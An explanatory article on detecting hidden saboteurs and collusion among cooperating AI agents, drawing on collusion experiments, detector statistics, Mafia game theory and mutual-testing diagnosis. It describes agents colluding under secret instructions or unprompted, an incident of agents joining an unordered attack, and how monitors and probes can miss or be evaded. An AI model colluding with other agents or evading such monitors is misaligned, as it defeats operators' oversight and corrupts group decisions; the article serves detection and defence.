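# Detecting hidden adversaries and collusion among cooperating AI agents

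## What a hidden adversary is and what a detector can see

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is usually a language model (a program that reads and writes text) with a role, instructions and some tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The agents send one another messages, write to shared files, pass on subtasks and sometimes vote. A *hidden adversary* is an agent that appears to cooperate while pursuing a goal the group's operator did not approve. A *saboteur* is a hidden adversary whose goal is to make the group's work worse. Two or more agents that coordinate on a goal of their own inside the group form a *coalition*. Their coordination is *collusion* when it departs from the objective the operator gave the group.

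The problem is older than language models. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied networks in which some components send false information to others, and economists have long searched bidding records for signs of cartels. Language-model agents complicate the problem because they communicate in ordinary prose, which leaves a lot of room for persuasion, and because many of them may be copies of the same model.

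Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They count a system as multi-agent if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same model. A single agent that drafts, criticises and checks its own answer does not count, however many steps it takes.

### Five reviewers and a vote

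Suppose a software company has five agents that review every proposed change to its code. Each agent reads the change, posts comments, reads the others' comments and votes to accept or reject. Three matching votes decide the outcome. One change contains a serious flaw, and at least one of the five agents has the goal of getting it accepted.

Real products come fairly close to this. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an announcement from March 2026, describes a team of agents that search a change for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank it by severity. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* explains that each agent looks for a different class of issue and that the verification step filters out false positives. A human still approves or blocks the change, whereas in the imaginary company the vote decides.

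If each reviewer looks for a different class of bug, a disloyal reviewer may be the only agent looking for the flaw it wants to let through. A verification step that checks reported bugs will not catch one that nobody reported. Anthropic says that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that the reported bugs are mostly real, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents notice bugs and leave them out.

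### Where disloyalty comes from

The disloyal reviewer may be a compromised or third-party model. Somebody else trained or controls it, and its goal differs from the company's. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a hidden objective can be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company could then read every instruction it wrote and find nothing wrong.

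Alternatively, an ordinary model may have received a secret instruction. This kind of adversary is the easiest to study because the experimenter knows which agents received the instruction. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a shared conversation and secretly told two of them to coordinate. In the control runs, all four had honest instructions. An agent does not always follow a disloyal instruction, so the team audited the runs and kept only those in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan. With GPT-OSS-20B, three of the six families of scenarios yielded no usable collusion because every attempt ended in a refusal or failed the audit.

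Finally, an agent can turn against its task without being asked. In July 2026, about 700 agents being tested at OpenAI joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that no one had ordered, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Nakamura and colleagues have a compact way to keep the last two cases apart. Let $F_n(x)$ be the value of a joint outcome $x$ under the operator's objective, and $F_c(x)$ its value under the coalition's. An agent then behaves as if it were maximising

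$$(1-\lambda)\,F_n(x) + \lambda\,F_c(x),$$

where $\lambda = 0$ is full loyalty and $\lambda = 1$ is complete indifference to the operator's goal. No agent computes this number. It is an auditor's device, and it comes in two versions: the $\lambda$ that the prompt specifies and the $\lambda$ that the agent's behaviour suggests. *Instructed collusion* starts from a specified value above zero. *Emergent collusion*, which Nakamura and colleagues call unprompted, is a specified value of zero with an observed value above it. There is also the reverse mismatch, where the prompt asks for collusion and the behaviour shows next to none.

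An attacker can harm a group without a disloyal member. Yang and colleagues also describe attackers who plant content outside the system, come in as ordinary users, or control shared machinery such as the message router. A loyal reviewer that reads a poisoned document and passes its contents on is a victim, though the other reviewers may suffer as much as they would from a disloyal one. The harms in the survey range from leaked secrets to agents that block one another's work. Two of them directly concern the five reviewers: a corrupted group decision, and a loss of independence among members when the group relies on their separate judgements.

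### Saboteurs, coalitions and honest mistakes

A lone saboteur among the five has one vote and must persuade two loyal reviewers. Two saboteurs working together need to persuade only one, and they can back up each other's arguments so that a loyal reviewer seems to hear two separate opinions. Three disloyal agents can win the vote by themselves, because the group no longer has an *honest majority*, meaning that more than half of the agents are loyal to the task.

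Coalitions have to coordinate, which gives a detector an additional signal. Rose and colleagues treat collusion as a collective anomaly: each colluder may look only mildly unusual, while the pattern across the group is clearly odd. Under their working definition, a subgroup colludes when all its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all then take a harmful action. Coordination is broader, since it can happen without communication and without leaving anyone worse off.

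The definition deliberately leaves out motives. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) had defined collusion in terms of utilities, where the colluders gain and a victim loses. Rose and colleagues object that it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities, and that operators are concerned with the harm. They would have liked to also require that the harmful action would not have happened without the messages. But testing this means rerunning the conversation with messages removed, which an operator often cannot do, so they require only correlation.

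This concession matters because two loyal reviewers who discuss a change, misread it in the same way and approve it would meet both conditions. Something like this may have happened in the team's own data. They borrowed a set-up in which two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug keeps the agents from sending enough of it for a proper check. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, but a language-model judge found collusive reasoning in what the agents wrote in only 2 of those 229. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour in the other 227 was deliberate or just poor judgement.

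A single bad vote is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose, as an invented example, that loyal reviewers miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, that a saboteur always lets it through, and that one reviewer in a hundred is a saboteur. One missed flaw then raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to just over 3%. Five misses in a row raise it to about 80%, if a loyal reviewer's misses are independent of one another. They may well not be, because a loyal model with a blind spot for this kind of flaw would produce the same record.

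### Four kinds of evidence

Messages are the most obvious evidence. A *transcript monitor*, which may be a person or another program, reads what the agents write and judges whether they are loyal. But agents' actions don't always match their messages. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude in text and then often chose harmless actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents even when they did little harm, and it would miss agents that act harmfully but write nothing suspicious.

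Actions and outcomes can fill that gap. In one experiment by Rose and colleagues, two of four agents playing blackjack secretly shared information about the card count. The partner who placed the large bets revealed the scheme because its bets correlated with the true count (0.42), while the honest players' correlations were close to zero. The researchers could measure this because they knew the true count. Evidence from outcomes always needs a known reference like this, and in code review it may not be available until months later, when the flaw causes a failure.

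A detector can also use what the agents report about one another. Peers have often watched a suspect more closely than any outside monitor, but they may also be its accomplices. Yang and colleagues warn that even among loyal agents, agreement alone does not establish independent support, because agents that share a model, a prompt or a source can all make the same mistake.

The remaining kind of evidence is *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a property, such as deception, in those numbers. Using a probe requires *white-box access*, which includes the model's internal computation, rather than *black-box access*, which covers only what an agent says and does. Activations are useful because they do not depend on what an agent chooses to write down. However, a probe can learn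 to recognise an accidental feature of its training examples instead of the intended property, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may partly do so.

Who has which evidence depends on who runs the models. A company that runs open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines can have all four kinds. If it calls a closed model over the internet, the provider keeps the activations and may also keep part of the text. For example, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users get only a summary of the step-by-step reasoning of models like o3.

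A customer who rents an outside agent can see the least. A2A, a protocol through which one agent delegates work to another, treats the agent receiving the work as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the customer gets only a card describing the agent, an identifier for the task, the states the task passes through, messages and the finished product, and not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. If the company in the example rents its fifth reviewer this way, it can read that reviewer's comments, count its vote and ask the other four reviewers what they think.

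| Observer | Messages | Actions and outcomes | Peers' testimony | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator running open-weight models itself | All, including written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator calling a closed model | Yes, with reasoning perhaps only in summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer renting an outside agent | Only what the agent sends | The agent's visible acts and finished work | Only from the customer's own agents | No |
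| Provider of a closed model | Those that pass through its model | Partly | Partly | Yes, for its own model |

Most published experiments assume that a detector can see more than final outputs. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 recorded full traces and another 20 recorded individual agents' messages or actions. The other four recorded only outcomes or final outputs. A detector that does well with detailed records may be of little use to the customer with the rented reviewer.

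### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each team, or each agent, a suspicion score. The operator picks a threshold and investigates whatever scores above it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that the detector flags. *Recall* is the share of real cases that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

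Detection results also depend on what counts as a case. Rose and colleagues ask whether anyone in a team colluded, which is an easier question than who did. Security research already has a similar problem with a different measure. Thirteen of the studies audited by Yang and colleagues compute an "attack success rate", but they count different events, so 60% in one study cannot be compared with 60% in another.

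AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most guilty cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low. When Rose and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to test their probes on kinds of teamwork absent from the training data, one of the best methods averaged an AUROC of 0.92 but had a recall of only 0.38 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That recall figure is rough because this part of the benchmark was built around 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of almost 3%.

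Why insist on 1%? Because most teams are presumably honest. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 teams and 10 of them collude. A detector with a recall of 0.45 at a 1% false-alarm rate catches 4.5 of the 10 on average. It also flags 1% of the 990 honest teams, which makes 9.9 false alarms. Of 14.4 alarms, then, 4.5 are right, or 31%. With the measured recall of 0.38 the share falls to 28%. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of teams collude and the detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

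$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate $\pi$. If 100 of the 1,000 teams colluded, the detector with recall 0.45 would be right in 83% of its alarms. Nobody knows the true rate for deployed systems, so the detector's test results alone are not enough to judge how far to trust an alarm.

Whether 31% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. An investigator who finds four or five coalitions by reading the logs of 14 teams instead of 1,000 has done well. An operator who automatically shuts down every flagged team will shut down mostly honest ones. In both cases, more than half of the colluding teams go undetected.

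Checking the same team repeatedly could help. If the detector had to flag a team on two separate occasions, and its errors on those occasions were independent, the 990 honest teams would produce only about 0.1 false alarms, but recall would fall to 0.2. Rose and colleagues propose a method from sequential statistics that makes better use of the evidence. After each interaction, the detector turns its score into a number $E_t$ that averages at most 1 for an honest team, whatever happened in earlier interactions. It multiplies these numbers into a running product, $W_t = E_t W_{t-1}$, starting from $W_0 = 1$, and raises the alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 100, and an honest team has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it, however long the monitoring lasts. This lets weak evidence accumulate over many code reviews. Rose and colleagues have left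 large-scale testing of the method to future work, and the guarantee depends on knowing how honest teams score, which is difficult when the teams do work unlike anything in the training data.

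## How a small informed group can beat a large uninformed one

A group of agents may have no usable detector for disloyal members. The loyal agents know that some of their peers could be disloyal but not which ones, while the disloyal agents know who is on each side. The party game Mafia (also known as Werewolf), created by Dmitry Davidoff in 1986, models this situation and is simple enough to analyze mathematically. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another, which makes them an *informed minority*. The other players, the citizens, know only their own roles.

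Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, asked how large the mafia has to be to stand a fair chance. In their version of the game, $M$ of the $R$ residents are mafia. Each day the surviving residents talk and then vote openly to eliminate one player, with ties broken at random. The eliminated player's role becomes public. Each night the mafia secretly choose a citizen to kill, so each day and night together remove two players. The citizens win if they eliminate every mafioso while some citizen is still alive, and the mafia win if they outlast the citizens. Players care only about whether their side wins, so a citizen will accept being eliminated if it helps the other citizens win.

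### Why the citizens should vote at random

If nobody has any special information, the citizens can do no better than to eliminate a random player. To draw lots in a way the mafia can't rig, every player picks a whole number from 0 to $R-1$, and all announce their numbers at the same moment. The group divides the sum by $R$ and uses the remainder to pick a player, and everyone is then supposed to vote to eliminate that player. Every remainder is equally likely as long as one citizen picks at random, however the mafia choose their numbers. The citizens can enforce the result as long as they have a majority.

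The players have to announce their numbers simultaneously. If they took turns, a mafioso who spoke last could pick a number that directs the vote against a citizen.

A cleverer plan can't beat the lottery, because the mafia can follow any plan the citizens adopt, behaving exactly as citizens would. Behaviour then carries no information about roles, so the vote eliminates a mafioso no more often than a random draw would. The mafia can continue this imitation until they have a majority, at which point no plan can save the citizens.

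The argument assumes that the hidden adversaries imitate honest members perfectly. In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010), for example, nobody turns red when accused. The results below are therefore a baseline for a group with no evidence, and a group that can pick up even faint clues should do better.

The original analysis by Braverman and colleagues has the mafia vote for whoever the lottery selects. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, points out that the mafia can do better when the two sides are equal in number. With two mafiosi and two citizens left, obeying the lottery gives the mafia a 3/4 chance of winning. If they instead vote together against a citizen whenever the lottery selects a mafioso, they force a tie, and their chance rises to 7/8. This can happen only when an even number of players vote, so it makes no difference in a game that starts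 by day with seven players.

### The mafia's chances in a small game

Let $w(R,M)$ be the mafia's chance of winning when a day begins with $R$ residents and $M$ mafiosi. The lottery hits a mafioso with probability $M/R$, and a citizen dies that night either way. So

$$w(R,M)=\frac{M}{R}\,w(R-2,M-1)+\frac{R-M}{R}\,w(R-2,M),$$

with $w=0$ when no mafiosi are left and $w=1$ when they are in the majority.

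A single mafioso among seven players has to survive three votes, held among seven, five and three players:

$$w(7,1)=\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{3}=\frac{48}{105}\approx 46\%.$$

For two mafiosi, it is easiest to work up from the end of the game. With three players left, one mafioso wins with probability 2/3 and two have already won. With five players left, one mafioso has a chance of 8/15, and two have $\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{5}\cdot 1=\frac{13}{15}$. Then

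$$w(7,2)=\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{8}{15}+\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{13}{15}=\frac{81}{105}\approx 77\%.$$

Two mafiosi in a group of seven win more than three-quarters of their games. In a group of five, the size of the code-review team, even a lone mafioso wins 53% of the time.

An extra citizen can hurt the citizens' chances. Migdał shows that one mafioso among six players wins 31% of the time, compared with 46% among seven. Both games have three votes, but the seventh player makes each vote less likely to hit the mafioso. An eighth player would give the citizens a fourth vote and cut the mafioso's chance to 27%. The effect persists in large groups, where adding the citizen who makes the total odd multiplies a lone mafioso's chance by a factor that approaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

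### The square-root law

In large games the mafia can be a tiny fraction of the population and still win, because citizens die by day and by night while mafiosi die only by day. Each round, the population loses two of its $R$ members, or $2/R$ of the total. The $M$ mafiosi lose $M/R$ members on average, or $1/R$ of their number, so they shrink half as fast proportionally. By the time the population has fallen to a quarter of its original size, the mafia have fallen only to about half of theirs, which means $M/\sqrt{R}$ stays roughly constant. If 64 mafiosi start among 10,000 residents, about six of them will remain when 100 residents are left, and their share will have grown from 0.64% to 6%.

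Braverman and colleagues make this precise with a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a perfectly fair game is the standard example. Here the quantity is

$$X=\frac{M(M-1)}{R}.$$

After one round, its expected value is

$$\frac{M}{R}\cdot\frac{(M-1)(M-2)}{R-2}+\frac{R-M}{R}\cdot\frac{M(M-1)}{R-2}=\frac{M(M-1)}{R}\cdot\frac{(M-2)+(R-M)}{R-2}=\frac{M(M-1)}{R}.$$

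With two mafiosi among seven players, for example, $X$ is 2/7. After a round, $X$ is 0 with probability 2/7 and 2/5 with probability 5/7, so its average is still 2/7.

If the mafia start with $M=\eta\sqrt{R}$ members, where $\eta$ (eta) is fixed, then $X$ starts at no more than $\eta^2$, however large the population is. When only $n$ players are left, the average of $X$ is still at most $\eta^2$, but $X$ would have to be around $n/4$ for the mafia to make up half of them. Because $X$ is never negative, the probability of this is at most about $4\eta^2/n$. Choosing a large enough fixed $n$ keeps this probability below one half. The citizens then often still have a majority when $n$ players remain, and from there they have some chance of winning that doesn't depend on $R$.

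A second quantity, which tends to rise over time, gives the matching guarantee for the mafia. Together the two arguments yield the *square-root law*. When $M$ is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{R}$, both sides keep a real chance of winning however large the population is. The mafia almost always win when the multiple is very large and almost always lose when it is very small.

The proof doesn't give the multiple of $\sqrt{R}$ that makes the game fair, so Braverman and colleagues estimated it by simulating 2,000 games at each size. The sides were about even near $M=0.643\sqrt{R}$, which is roughly 6 mafiosi among 100 residents or 64 among 10,000. In three more simulated games, with a million residents and 1,000 mafiosi, $X$ changed smoothly and almost predictably for most of the 500,000 rounds and became erratic only near the end, so luck matters mainly among the last few survivors.

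Yao (2008) argued in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* that the theorem does not imply the square-root law. Yao's counterexample is a hypothetical formula for the mafia's chances, $M/(R+M)$, which appears to satisfy the theorem even though the mafia would need a fixed share of the population to compete. The counterexample fails because its bounds change with $R$, while those of Braverman and colleagues depend only on $\eta$.

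Yao also derived explicit bounds. For a mafia of at most $k$ members,

$$\frac{\sqrt{2k-2}}{k}\cdot\frac{M}{\sqrt{R}}\;\le\; w(R,M)\;\le\; R^{1/100}\cdot\frac{M}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

For 64 mafiosi among 10,000 residents, these bounds put the mafia's chance of winning between 11% and 70%. The upper bound is slightly too low for some small games. With one mafioso among seven residents, it is 39%, while the exact chance is 46%. A larger constant fixes this. The lower bound weakens as the number of mafiosi grows, so the martingale proof better supports the law in very large populations.

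Yao's generalisation covers games with a different ratio of votes to killings. Braverman and colleagues had conjectured that if $d$ out of every $r$ eliminations are votes and the rest are killings, the sides are comparable when $M$ is of order $R^{d/r}$. Yao sketches a proof for a simplified game in which all the votes in a cycle eliminate members of the same side. With two votes for every killing, the exponent is 2/3, so if the population grows 100-fold, the mafia must grow about 22-fold to keep the same odds, compared with 10-fold in the ordinary game.

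### What one detective changes

A detective is a citizen who learns one player's true side each night. Only the detective sees the result, and the mafia don't know who the detective is.

With even one detective, the square-root law no longer holds, and the mafia need a fixed fraction of the population. Braverman and colleagues prove that if the mafia make up a fixed share $\eta$ of a large population, below 1/49 or about 2%, their chance of winning stays strictly between 0 and 1, and it goes to zero as the share shrinks. In a population of ten billion, a million mafiosi is ten times the square root of the population, so without a detective they would almost certainly win. With one, the bounds in the proof give the citizens at least an 89% chance. Near the 2% limit, the bounds guarantee the citizens less than a 1% chance.

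Having a detective find mafiosi and name them doesn't work, because the detective can expect to live for at most about $R/4$ rounds, long enough to check roughly half of the mafia. Even if the citizens eliminate all of those, the detective will be dead by then and the other half will still be far larger than the square root of the population.

The winning strategy has three stages. For the first $\sqrt{\eta}\,R$ rounds the detective checks random players and keeps quiet, while the citizens vote by lottery.

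The detective then makes a ranked list of living players known to be citizens, sends it privately to everyone on it, and asks the group to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves the list is genuine. If several players claim to be the detective, the group eliminates all of them in turn, so the mafia loses a member if one of them makes a false claim.

From then on, the listed citizens control the votes. Each day, the highest-ranked survivor on the list picks a random player who isn't on it and privately tells the other listed citizens. They all vote for that player in an anonymous ballot while the unlisted citizens abstain. If the listed citizens outnumber the mafia, their candidate wins, and all the citizens then vote for that player in the open vote.

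Once the detective has a list of citizens certified as loyal, day votes no longer eliminate anyone on it. The mafia can't tell who is on the list, so they kill listed citizens only by chance. In effect, the citizens have built an informed group of their own. Certifying loyal players is more useful than naming traitors because the certified players can keep coordinating after the detective dies.

This lesson applies when checks are scarce. For a game with many detectives, Braverman and colleagues use nearly the opposite plan. They divide the residents into sets, and each detective checks everyone in one set and names the mafiosi. With enough detectives, the mafia's chance of winning approaches zero for any mafia share below one half.

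The three-stage strategy depends on private messages, anonymous ballots and a detective whose claim the group can verify. If the messages were public, the mafia would read the list and start killing the people on it. They could also work out who was on it from the votes if the ballots weren't anonymous. In a version that needs neither private messages nor anonymous ballots, the detective waits until more than half of the survivors are certified citizens and then publishes the list. But the detective has to survive much longer, and the proof guarantees only a 1/108 probability of success, for a mafia below 1/72 of the population.

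In small games, a detective may make only a modest difference. Wang simulated games in which players couldn't falsely claim to be the detective or send private messages, and eliminated players' roles stayed secret. With four ordinary citizens, two mafiosi and one detective, the citizens won 35% of the time. According to Wang's formula, they would win 29% of the time if an ordinary citizen replaced the detective.

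### Optimal play when roles are secret

A short argument identifies the citizens' best strategy in Mafia, but for most games with secret roles it wasn't clear what "best" should mean. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires only that no single player can gain by changing strategy alone. A team can meet this condition with a poor joint plan if improving the plan would require several members to change together.

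*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different definition. The uninformed team chooses its joint strategy first, and the informed team, knowing that strategy, responds as well as it can. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is a joint strategy that gives the uninformed team the best result it can guarantee under these conditions.

The order in which the teams commit to their strategies matters. If the informed team had to commit first, the loyal players could agree on a long random password and all broadcast it at the start. Their opponents couldn't have planned for it, so everyone's role would be revealed.

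A small matching game shows how much private communication can help. Five players, one of them an adversary, simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the loyal team wins only if all five choices match. With public discussion alone, the team can guarantee only a 1 in 16 chance of winning, the same as with no discussion. Private channels raise this to 1 in 6. Suppose a trusted mediator privately recommends a choice to each player. Sometimes the mediator recommends the same number to everyone, and sometimes it gives one player the opposite number from the rest, in case that player is the adversary and does the reverse of what is recommended. The adversary can't tell which of these the mediator has done.

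The main theorem is that the players can imitate a mediator instead of using a real one if fewer than half of them are adversaries and they have private channels. They do this through *secure multi-party computation*, a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result without revealing each participant's input. Loyal players report what they know and follow the recommendations. Adversaries can lie, but only by sending reports that could plausibly have come from a loyal player.

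This reduces the game to a two-player game between the mediator and a single coordinated adversary, which a computer can solve efficiently if the number of players in the original game is fixed. Without private channels, or with adversaries who can't coordinate, finding the exact value becomes computationally hard in general, although adversaries who can't coordinate are no more dangerous than those who can.

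Carminati and colleagues applied the method to Avalon, a board game in which two spies hide among five or six players. Players choose teams for a series of missions, and any spy on a team can make its mission fail. The loyal side needs three successful missions to win. In some variants, a loyal player called Merlin knows who the spies are, but the spies win if they identify Merlin at the end. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin doesn't know about. Percival is a loyal player who knows which two players are Merlin and a spy called Morgana, but not which is which.

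| Special roles in Avalon | Loyal side's chance, five players | Loyal side's chance, six players |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

The 30% arises because five players can contain ten different pairs of spies, and the missions effectively give the loyal side three attempts to find a team of three without a spy. With Merlin, the loyal side always completes its missions under optimal play, and the spies are left to guess which of the three loyal players is Merlin. The loyal side can therefore use all of Merlin's knowledge without revealing who Merlin is. Most of the advantage disappears, however, if Merlin can see only one of the two spies.

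These values assume private channels and flawless play. Some of them are exact fractions such as 731/1782, from which Carminati and colleagues infer that people would probably find the strategies inscrutable. They also expect optimal communication to look more like a cryptographic protocol than a conversation, so someone reading the transcript might have trouble telling it from a conspiracy.

### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

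Carminati and colleagues list AI alignment as a possible application of their theory, and researchers have already had language models play games of this kind. But several assumptions behind the results don't hold for a working team of agents.

The most important difference is that eliminating a player in the Mafia model makes their role public, while shutting down an AI agent does not. The detective can therefore prove that a list of verified players is genuine by volunteering to be eliminated. An AI agent that claimed to have verified its colleagues could not prove its honesty this way, and even its instructions may not show a hidden goal.

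The game also ends when the last mafioso is gone, but an operator doesn't know how many hidden adversaries there are, if any. Removing agents by lottery from an entirely loyal team would destroy the team.

AI agents also can't normally kill a colleague every night. Without the killings, the square-root law no longer holds, because a lottery removes agents from both sides in proportion to their numbers, leaving a 1% minority at about 1% on average. The law therefore gives no reason to think that 64 saboteurs could take over a system of 10,000 agents. A similar effect could return if adversaries could get loyal agents removed, for instance by making false accusations that the operator believed.

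Other assumptions make the adversaries too strong. Mafiosi know all their allies, coordinate perfectly and never give themselves away. Saboteurs in a real system may not know about one another, and their messages or actions may leave traces.

The detective, on the other hand, is unrealistically accurate. Suppose that 2% of a large population is disloyal and that a check wrongly clears a disloyal agent 10% of the time. A list of 1,000 cleared agents would then contain about two disloyal ones on average, and would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one. A single infiltrator could leak the whole list, which the three-stage strategy needs to keep secret.

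The communication requirements are easier to meet. Software can collect votes simultaneously, hide who cast them and deliver private messages, if the agents can trust whoever runs it. Even that trust may be partly unnecessary. *A Moderatorless Protocol for Werewolf* (Kitamura, Kiya and Ono, 2026) replaces the game's human moderator with face-down cards and verifiable shuffles that every player can watch. The protocol can also test a player's role without a moderator, but this relies on the role being written on a card, and there is no such record of an AI agent's loyalty.

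## Finding liars from what agents say about each other

In Mafia, only the detective could check other players, and the detective was never wrong. Suppose instead that every agent in a group judges whether the others are loyal and reports to the operator. Loyal agents judge correctly and report honestly. Disloyal ones may accuse loyal agents, vouch for each other, or tell the truth when it helps them. If most of the agents are loyal, the operator can work out which ones are.

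### Eliminating agents in pairs

The method in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (Wildon, 2009) starts by pairing the agents and asking each about the other. If either accuses its partner, at least one of them is disloyal, since the accusation is either true or a lie. The operator sets both aside. This removes at most one loyal agent for each disloyal one, so the loyal agents keep their majority.

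If two agents vouch for each other, they are either both loyal or both liars, because a loyal agent wouldn't vouch for a liar. The operator keeps one of them to represent both.

When the number of agents is odd, one has no partner. The operator keeps that agent if the number of vouching pairs is even and drops it if the number is odd, which always leaves an odd number of agents. Keeping one agent from each vouching pair could at worst reduce the loyal agents' lead to a tie, and a tie is impossible with an odd number of agents. The operator repeats the process until one agent is left. That agent must be loyal, and it can then say which of the others are loyal.

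Take five code reviewers, of whom A, B and C are loyal and D and E are saboteurs. Apart from swapping names within each side, there are only three ways to pair them:

| Pairs | No partner | What happens | Last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | E | A and B vouch for each other. C accuses D. With one vouching pair, the operator drops E. | A |
| A–D, B–E | C | A accuses D and B accuses E. With no vouching pairs, the operator keeps C. | C |
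| A–B, D–E | C | If D and E vouch for each other, A, D and C go on to another round, where D loses any pairing. If either accuses the other, both are out and the operator drops C. | A or C |

The saboteurs have a real choice only in the last row, and they are found whichever option they choose. The procedure takes at most ten judgements, compared with 20 if every reviewer judged every other.

This method fails once liars make up half of the group. With two loyal reviewers and two saboteurs, the loyal pair vouch for each other and accuse the saboteurs, but the saboteurs can also vouch for each other and accuse the loyal pair. The operator has no way to tell which pair is loyal. *Searching for knights and spies* (2014) notes that without a strict loyal majority, even asking every permitted question may leave everyone's identity uncertain.

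The operator also has to know from some other source that most of the reviewers are loyal. If three of the five were saboteurs and behaved as a loyal majority would, the procedure would certify a saboteur with no sign of error.

### How many judgements a diagnosis needs

Engineers met this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted computers to locate their own broken parts. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (technical report 1966, journal paper 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien modelled a computer as a set of units that test one another. A working unit gives correct results, while a faulty one may give any result. The researchers asked which arrangements of tests would always reveal every faulty unit if at most $t$ units were faulty.

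There must be at least $2t+1$ units, for the same reason that pairwise elimination needs a loyal majority, and at least $t$ others must test each unit. If fewer than $t$ others tested a unit, they could all be faulty and the limit of $t$ faults would still allow one more. The results could then be identical whether or not the unit itself was faulty. Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other.

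Whether the operator can identify every saboteur depends on how many reviewers judge each one. Suppose the five reviewers are arranged in a circle and each judges only the next, so A judges B, and so on round to E, who judges A. The operator knows that there are at most two saboteurs. If E accuses A and everyone else vouches for the next reviewer, A must be a saboteur. If A were loyal, E would have lied, D would have vouched for a liar, and C would have vouched for D, which makes three saboteurs, one more than the limit. But the operator can't tell whether B is loyal, because only A judged B. If each reviewer judges the next two instead, for ten judgements in all, the operator can always identify every saboteur.

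The sparse circle is still useful if the operator can deal with saboteurs one at a time. With at most two saboteurs among five reviewers, it always exposes at least one if there are any. The operator can then replace that reviewer and ask again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis. For 14 units with up to six faulty, their 24-test design always locates a faulty unit if one exists, while finding all the faulty units at once would take at least 84 tests. But the method was meant for machines whose broken parts an engineer can swap for good ones. A replacement agent running the same compromised model would have the same hidden goal.

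### When agents can judge only their neighbours

In large groups, requiring $t$ testers for each agent takes a great many judgements. If as many as 499 of 1,000 agents might be disloyal, each agent needs at least 499 judges, which comes to nearly half a million judgements. Far fewer are enough if the goal is to identify almost every agent rather than all of them. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) prove in *Corruption Detection on Networks* that each agent then needs only a fixed number of neighbours, however large the group, as long as the network is a good *expander*.

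An expander is a network without bottlenecks. Every small set of agents has more neighbours outside the set than members, and any two large enough sets have at least one link between them.

The operator first links all neighbours who vouch for each other, which sorts the agents into clusters that are each entirely loyal or entirely disloyal. Loyal neighbours always vouch for each other, so two loyal agents end up in different clusters only if no path of loyal agents connects them. In an expander, nearly all loyal agents are in one cluster. If loyal agents are a comfortable majority, this cluster contains more than half of the group, so it can't be a cluster of liars. Its members' reports then show which of their neighbours are loyal, and those neighbours include almost every agent.

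When honest agents outnumber liars by only one or two, the liars may form a cluster nearly as large as the honest one. The reports still contain enough information to tell the clusters apart, but Alon and colleagues show that the computation is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

In a poorly connected network, an operator may be unable to confirm that any agent is loyal, even when liars are rare. For example, 10,000 agents could form a ring in which each judges its two neighbours. Liars at 100 evenly spaced positions accuse both neighbours and divide the ring into 100 stretches of 99 agents. One stretch also consists entirely of liars, who vouch for each other and accuse the liars on either side of the stretch, just as loyal agents would. All 100 stretches look the same to the operator, who therefore can't be certain that any particular agent is loyal, although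 just 199 agents, or slightly under 2%, are liars.

Certainty is a demanding standard, though. If the disloyal stretch is equally likely to be any of the 100, an agent picked from any one stretch is loyal with 99% probability, which would be enough for many operators.

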